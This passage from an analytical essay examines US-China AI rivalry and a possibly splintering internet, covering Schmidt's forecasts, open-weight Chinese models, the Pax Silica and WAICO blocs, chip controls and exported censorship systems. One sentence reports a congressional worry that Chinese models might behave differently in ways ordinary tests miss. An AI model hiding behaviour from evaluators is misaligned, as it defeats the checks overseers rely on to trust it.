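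On 1 July 2026 the Ukrainian newspaper ZN.UA covered his public discussion with the economist Alan Blinder in *«Китай у ШІ відстає від нас лише на пів року»*, whose headline attributes to him the view that China is only half a year behind the United States. He gave about the same figure at the Masters of Scale summit in San Francisco on 22 October, according to China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026). If the expo video dates from 2025, his estimate had stopped falling by then. That would fit the index SCSP used, which shows China catching up fastest before February 2025.

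Schmidt's commission had wanted to keep America two generations ahead in semiconductors. In the video, however, ITHome reported, he said that he and others in government had worked hard to keep AI chips out of China, and that the policy had seemed to work but had begun to fail. Chinese engineers had built top models on weaker hardware, including Huawei's Ascend chips, and had used software to get around its limits.

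But a six-month lag does not prove that the controls failed, because without them China might have been level or ahead. If SCSP is right about distillation, Chinese companies also made up for scarce chips partly by learning from American models, which tighter chip controls would not stop. Schmidt has a financial stake in the answer, because alarm about China helps to justify building more data-centre capacity. He told Blinder that he now had a data-centre business and that a gigawatt of capacity cost about $50 billion.

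According to China Daily, Schmidt went further at the October summit and predicted that most countries would use Chinese AI models. He credited China with lower costs and faster deployment, and said that the competition was not zero-sum, that China was not America's enemy and that the two should work together through rational dialogue. China Daily is a state newspaper with an incentive to select such remarks, and its report is only a few sentences long. But the remarks fit his record, since he had called the rivalry a "stable tension" in 2020 and his commission had wanted regular talks with Beijing. They fit less well with Bajraktari's "zero-sum game".

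### Open-weight models and the internet of 2018

"Most countries will use Chinese models" describes a different kind of influence from the 2018 forecast, though the two sound alike. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model answers, and run the model on their own computers. The developer can't see what users then ask or switch off their copies. By contrast, the company behind a Chinese messaging app runs the service and can read, block or report what passes through it.

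A model trained to avoid subjects that Beijing forbids will also avoid them in Nairobi, at least until somebody retrains it, so downloading a model can bring some Chinese control with it. But the download does not filter internet traffic at a country's border or require people to use their real names online, so it does not bring the Chinese-style controls that test (b) requires.

Open-weight models also spread across blocs. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, often in ways that were hard to track. An American company can run one on American chips in an American data centre. Its technology stack, the layers from minerals and chips up to applications, is then Chinese in one layer and American in the rest, so it is hard to assign to either half of a divided internet.

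The committee preferred a comparison with Huawei, whose equipment spread through small American carriers because it was cheap and it worked, and then cost billions of dollars to remove. The comparison is a fair warning about dependence, because a company can build a product around a model just as a carrier builds a network around a switch. The committee also thought that Chinese models might behave differently from others in ways ordinary tests would miss. The comparison is weaker as a warning about control, because a downloaded model can run without its maker.

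That difference lasts only while the good models stay open. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, argued that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain free to download, and the House committee believed Chinese developers had already begun making money from their popularity. Users could keep their old copies, but to use newer models they might have to send their questions to a service run by a Chinese company under Chinese law. That would be much closer to what Schmidt described to Cowen.

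Meanwhile, China is giving away models that governments can inspect, alter and keep, which SCSP's "AGI for Peace" would hold back. A government that wants such models will find the Chinese offer more attractive, whatever it thinks of Chinese politics. According to ITHome, Schmidt objected that these models were largely outside the control of the United States or anyone else, whereas in 2018 he had worried that Chinese technology would bring too much control.

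## How far the split had gone by December 2026

On 12 December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a version of the single technology coalition that Schmidt's commission had asked for in 2021. It aims to secure what AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models. The Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026) lists the other first signatories as Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Britain. China followed in July 2026 with the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai.

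The United States and China each now lead a formal group of countries on AI, which neither did in 2018. But a country can join a group without changing whose chips, models or networks it uses, and the split has gone much further in some of these than in others.

### What Pax Silica commits its members to

Ten new members joined Pax Silica in one week of June 2026. Free Press Journal's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative, Signs San Francisco Declaration* lists them as Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Panama and the European Union. They brought the total to 24, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*.

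Two members, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, are monarchies and would not have fitted easily into the commission's coalition, which was meant to support democratic values. The *Pax Silica Declaration* does not mention democracy or human rights, and it usually calls suitable partners "trusted".

Tao reported that the European Commission had confirmed the declaration is not legally binding. Its signatories "recognize", "encourage", "seek" and "intend", and their firmest commitment is only that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the whole technology stack. They created no secretariat, budget or penalties, and nothing in the text stops a member from joining another group.

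The EU joined the American-led group partly in the hope of needing America less. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presented the signature as a contribution to the EU's "tech sovereignty", a policy that includes depending less on American suppliers. France, according to Tao, called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe".

On 15 November 2026 ten governments, the original seven plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration. Maxwell (2026) explained in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* that they agreed to protect sensitive technology, including the materials and manufacturing knowledge behind it, and critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy systems, communications and digital platforms. Five working groups are to cover innovation policy, the use of AI in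 industry, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and the security of the technology itself.

Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign within days. The Dutch signature would matter most for chips because ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones.

The new text imposes no tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) pointed out. Free Press Journal, citing the *Financial Times*, wrote that the signatories wanted a joint list of technologies to protect. According to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), they had neither a common control list nor binding joint limits on exports to China.

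The money is also uncertain. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but in *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026), Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much Congress had approved or the department had spent. In August the department offered up to $50 million for an AI system to check cargo, starting in Panama. It gave applicants eight days to apply, and the public listing put the programme's total funding at $0. By 17 November the outlet had been unable to confirm a winner.

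The critics are therefore right that Pax Silica obliges its members to do very little. It could still matter a good deal as a forum where officials coordinate their national laws, because such laws have done the most to separate the American and Chinese chip industries. The most important are American, Dutch and Japanese export controls, all of which predate Pax Silica. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), writing about India's membership, noted that some people already saw the group as a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the supply of chips.

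The physical projects may prove harder than the diplomacy. The Philippine government has agreed to develop a large industrial hub under Pax Silica, and more than 70 organisations have formed a network to oppose it, Maxwell reported. They fear it will strain water and electricity supplies and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people.

### WAICO

Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to found WAICO on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (相, 2026) names Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan among the Asian signatories. Nine more countries had joined by mid-August, bringing the total to 38, according to Stanciuc's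 *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026).

WAICO has the firmer legal basis of the two groups. It is an intergovernmental organisation whose founding agreement governments have to approve at home. China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first of the 38 to do so, and the organisation was still preparing to become fully operational, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

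Its broad stated aims commit members to promoting AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair" but don't require them to buy Chinese equipment or censor anyone. China has separately promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years. Countries that can't yet build much AI of their own have good reason to sign.

The doctrine behind WAICO fits Schmidt's forecast less well than the organisation does. In a paper for a United Nations meeting in July, the Chinese government argued that countries should respect one another's "digital sovereignty" and "have the right to independently choose their paths" in technology. If governments took this literally, each would run its own national internet, which is closer to the splintering in *The New Digital Age* than to a network led from Beijing. But the doctrine does help Chinese-style controls spread, because it gives governments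 that want them a respectable reason to adopt them.

### The draft letter and Kazakhstan

In August Reuters obtained an undated draft of a State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed an American "AI Opportunity Statement" in June. The statement was a looser commitment than Pax Silica membership. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarised it as a pledge to favour pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation.

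A draft letter from Washington to the members of Pax Silica would add an exclusivity rule that they had never signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, quotes its warning that "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Qi and Yin (2026), in *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble*, give longer extracts, which say that a member cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives" that expect things at odds with what Washington expects. The draft does not mention China by name, and Reuters could not establish when Washington would send it.

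Kazakhstan, the only country known to have joined both groups, had prompted the alarm. Its AI minister went to Washington in June to join Pax Silica and to Shanghai three weeks later to sign the WAICO agreement, according to ABC News' *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026). Both sides want Kazakhstan because it has minerals that chipmakers need and cheap electricity for data centres. In 2026 it signed a deal worth up to $10 billion, involving the American chip company Nvidia, for a "data center valley". Chinese direct investment in the country reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025. "Everyone is hedging," the former Kazakh diplomat Dana Masalimova told ABC News.

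By October the State Department was making the letter's point in public. It told the same reporters that countries "can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica while substantively engaging" in a rival project. The word "substantively" would let Washington overlook a member that had signed China's agreement but done little to carry it out.

More than 100 countries belong to neither group, so the division is less clean than the single known overlap between the groups of 24 and 38 suggests. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argued that the contest gives such "swing countries" power, since Beijing needs to court third countries to build its coalition. They will have that power only while they can put off choosing a side.

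Beijing says AI belongs to all humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines through it. On 16 November a Foreign Ministry spokesperson answered the San Francisco Declaration by rejecting closed and exclusive "small circles". Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) added that excluding China would raise costs and that companies would lose markets. The economic point is reasonable, but the appeal to openness is less persuasive from a government that has blocked Google and Facebook at home for well over a decade. The US and Chinese governments were still dealing with each other. Donald Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen later that week, with AI and technology trade among the issues.

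### The shared internet

The economist García-Herrero (2026) points out in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* that earlier networks split at the surface but stayed connected underneath, because a network gains value with every person it reaches. The internet still fits this description. Each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach, and the neighbours pass this on until every network has a route to every other. Chinese and American carriers both take part in this exchange. Computers in both countries also look up names from the same master list, so a browser in Chicago can find an address ending in ".cn". The Great Firewall sits on top of this shared system and has not replaced it. The base of the internet has therefore not split by test (c), which requires the two systems to stop working together.

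The cables that carry internet traffic are becoming more political. In 2020 Google and Facebook dropped the Hong Kong end of a new Pacific cable after American security officials objected. The members of Pax Silica now "seek to build and deploy trusted information networks", including fibre-optic cables and data centres. If they build their cables around China, traffic between the two sides will still get through by longer routes.

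The split is much wider in the apps people use. China shuts out most of the big American platforms, while other countries have usually acted against particular Chinese apps. India blocked TikTok, WeChat and 57 others in June 2020, after a deadly clash on its border with China. The United States threatened to ban TikTok, then settled in January 2026 for a new American venture in which the Chinese owner, ByteDance, kept less than 20%.

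Russia is the best evidence of splintering into more than two parts. It is a founding member of WAICO, yet it is replacing WhatsApp and Telegram with its own app, Max, rather than with China's WeChat. India fits a two-way split better because it blocked Chinese apps, kept American ones and signed both Pax Silica declarations. Europe allows both Chinese and American apps under its own rules.

### Chinese equipment and Chinese-style controls

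Schmidt's argument about the Belt and Road Initiative depends on test (b), which requires a country to adopt both Chinese systems and Chinese-style controls. Many countries have adopted Chinese systems, but their censorship varies widely, and much of it didn't originate in China.

Brazil allowed Huawei to supply its 5G carriers. A Brazilian Supreme Court judge also blocked X for more than a month in 2024, in a public dispute over the company's refusal to obey Brazilian rulings, but lifted the block once X complied. In Kenya, Huawei helped build a police surveillance network for Nairobi, where people still use WhatsApp and Facebook.

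Indonesia is closer to the Chinese model. It requires foreign platforms to register and to remove material on demand, and in 2022 it briefly blocked PayPal and the games service Steam for failing to register. Saudi Arabia has filtered the web since the public gained access in 1999, long before Huawei opened its cloud region in Riyadh in 2023. The early central filter ran on American software.

Stronger evidence for Schmidt's fear comes from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company with ties to Fang Binxing, the engineer often called the father of the Great Firewall. In September 2025, more than 100,000 of the company's internal documents leaked. According to the researchers and journalists who studied them, Geedge had supplied filtering systems to Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Myanmar. Such a system can inspect a whole country's traffic and block tools for getting around censorship. A government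 that buys one gets both Chinese equipment and Chinese-style control, and these four countries come closest to meeting test (b).

Even here, the wish to censor came before the Chinese equipment. Amnesty International found that Pakistan had run its national monitoring system on technology from Sandvine, a Canadian company, before Geedge replaced it. Four countries is also far fewer than the "60-ish" Schmidt had in mind, although companies in this trade don't publish customer lists, so there may well be more. Kazakhstan is the oddest case because it has a Chinese filter and a data-centre deal involving Nvidia, and it belongs to both groups.

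### Chips and models

García-Herrero expects AI hardware to split and AI software to stay mixed. Very few companies can make advanced chips, the machines that print them, or the high-bandwidth memory that feeds them data. Officials can count these goods and stop them at a border. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and a government that wanted to ban it would have to police every developer who might have a copy.

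The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips and chipmaking machines to China since October 2022, but it has both tightened and loosened the limits. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had designed to fit the earlier limits. It allowed those sales again that summer, and in December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of the more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue.

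Restricted chips also reach China. In November 2026, Maxwell's news site, SFist, carried a report that leading Chinese models were trained on Nvidia chips that China wasn't supposed to have. If that is right, the chip restrictions are less effective than García-Herrero's argument requires, and the impressive performance of Chinese models is weaker evidence that China can manage without American chips.

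China has suppliers besides Huawei, and a company short of parts has a strong incentive to buy from them even if its own government objects. Qi and Yin, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, report that a worldwide memory shortage has driven Apple to test chips from two Chinese makers, CXMT and Yangtze Memory Technologies, possibly for devices it sells in China. They add that the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the administration did not want Apple to buy the chips.

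Use of AI models follows politics more closely than García-Herrero's account might suggest. Microsoft, which competes with Chinese developers, estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. The main American companies do not offer their chatbots in Belarus, Cuba or Russia, which is a simpler explanation for DeepSeek's share there than the three countries' role in founding WAICO. DeepSeek had very little of the market in North America and Europe, and roughly a tenth or more in several African countries. This is far short of Schmidt's October prediction that most countries would use Chinese models.

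These estimates are nearly a year old, and this market changes quickly. Figures for chatbot use can also leave out companies that run a downloaded Chinese model on their own computers. That omission matters in the United States, where few people use DeepSeek's own service but Chinese open-weight models are common.

Distillation still connects the two countries' developers, if the American accusations against Chinese firms are right. Beijing rejects the accusations. García-Herrero considers the practice almost impossible to police because it leaves little trace. That may overstate the difficulty, since Anthropic attributed millions of exchanges to particular firms, but by then the firms would already have had the answers.
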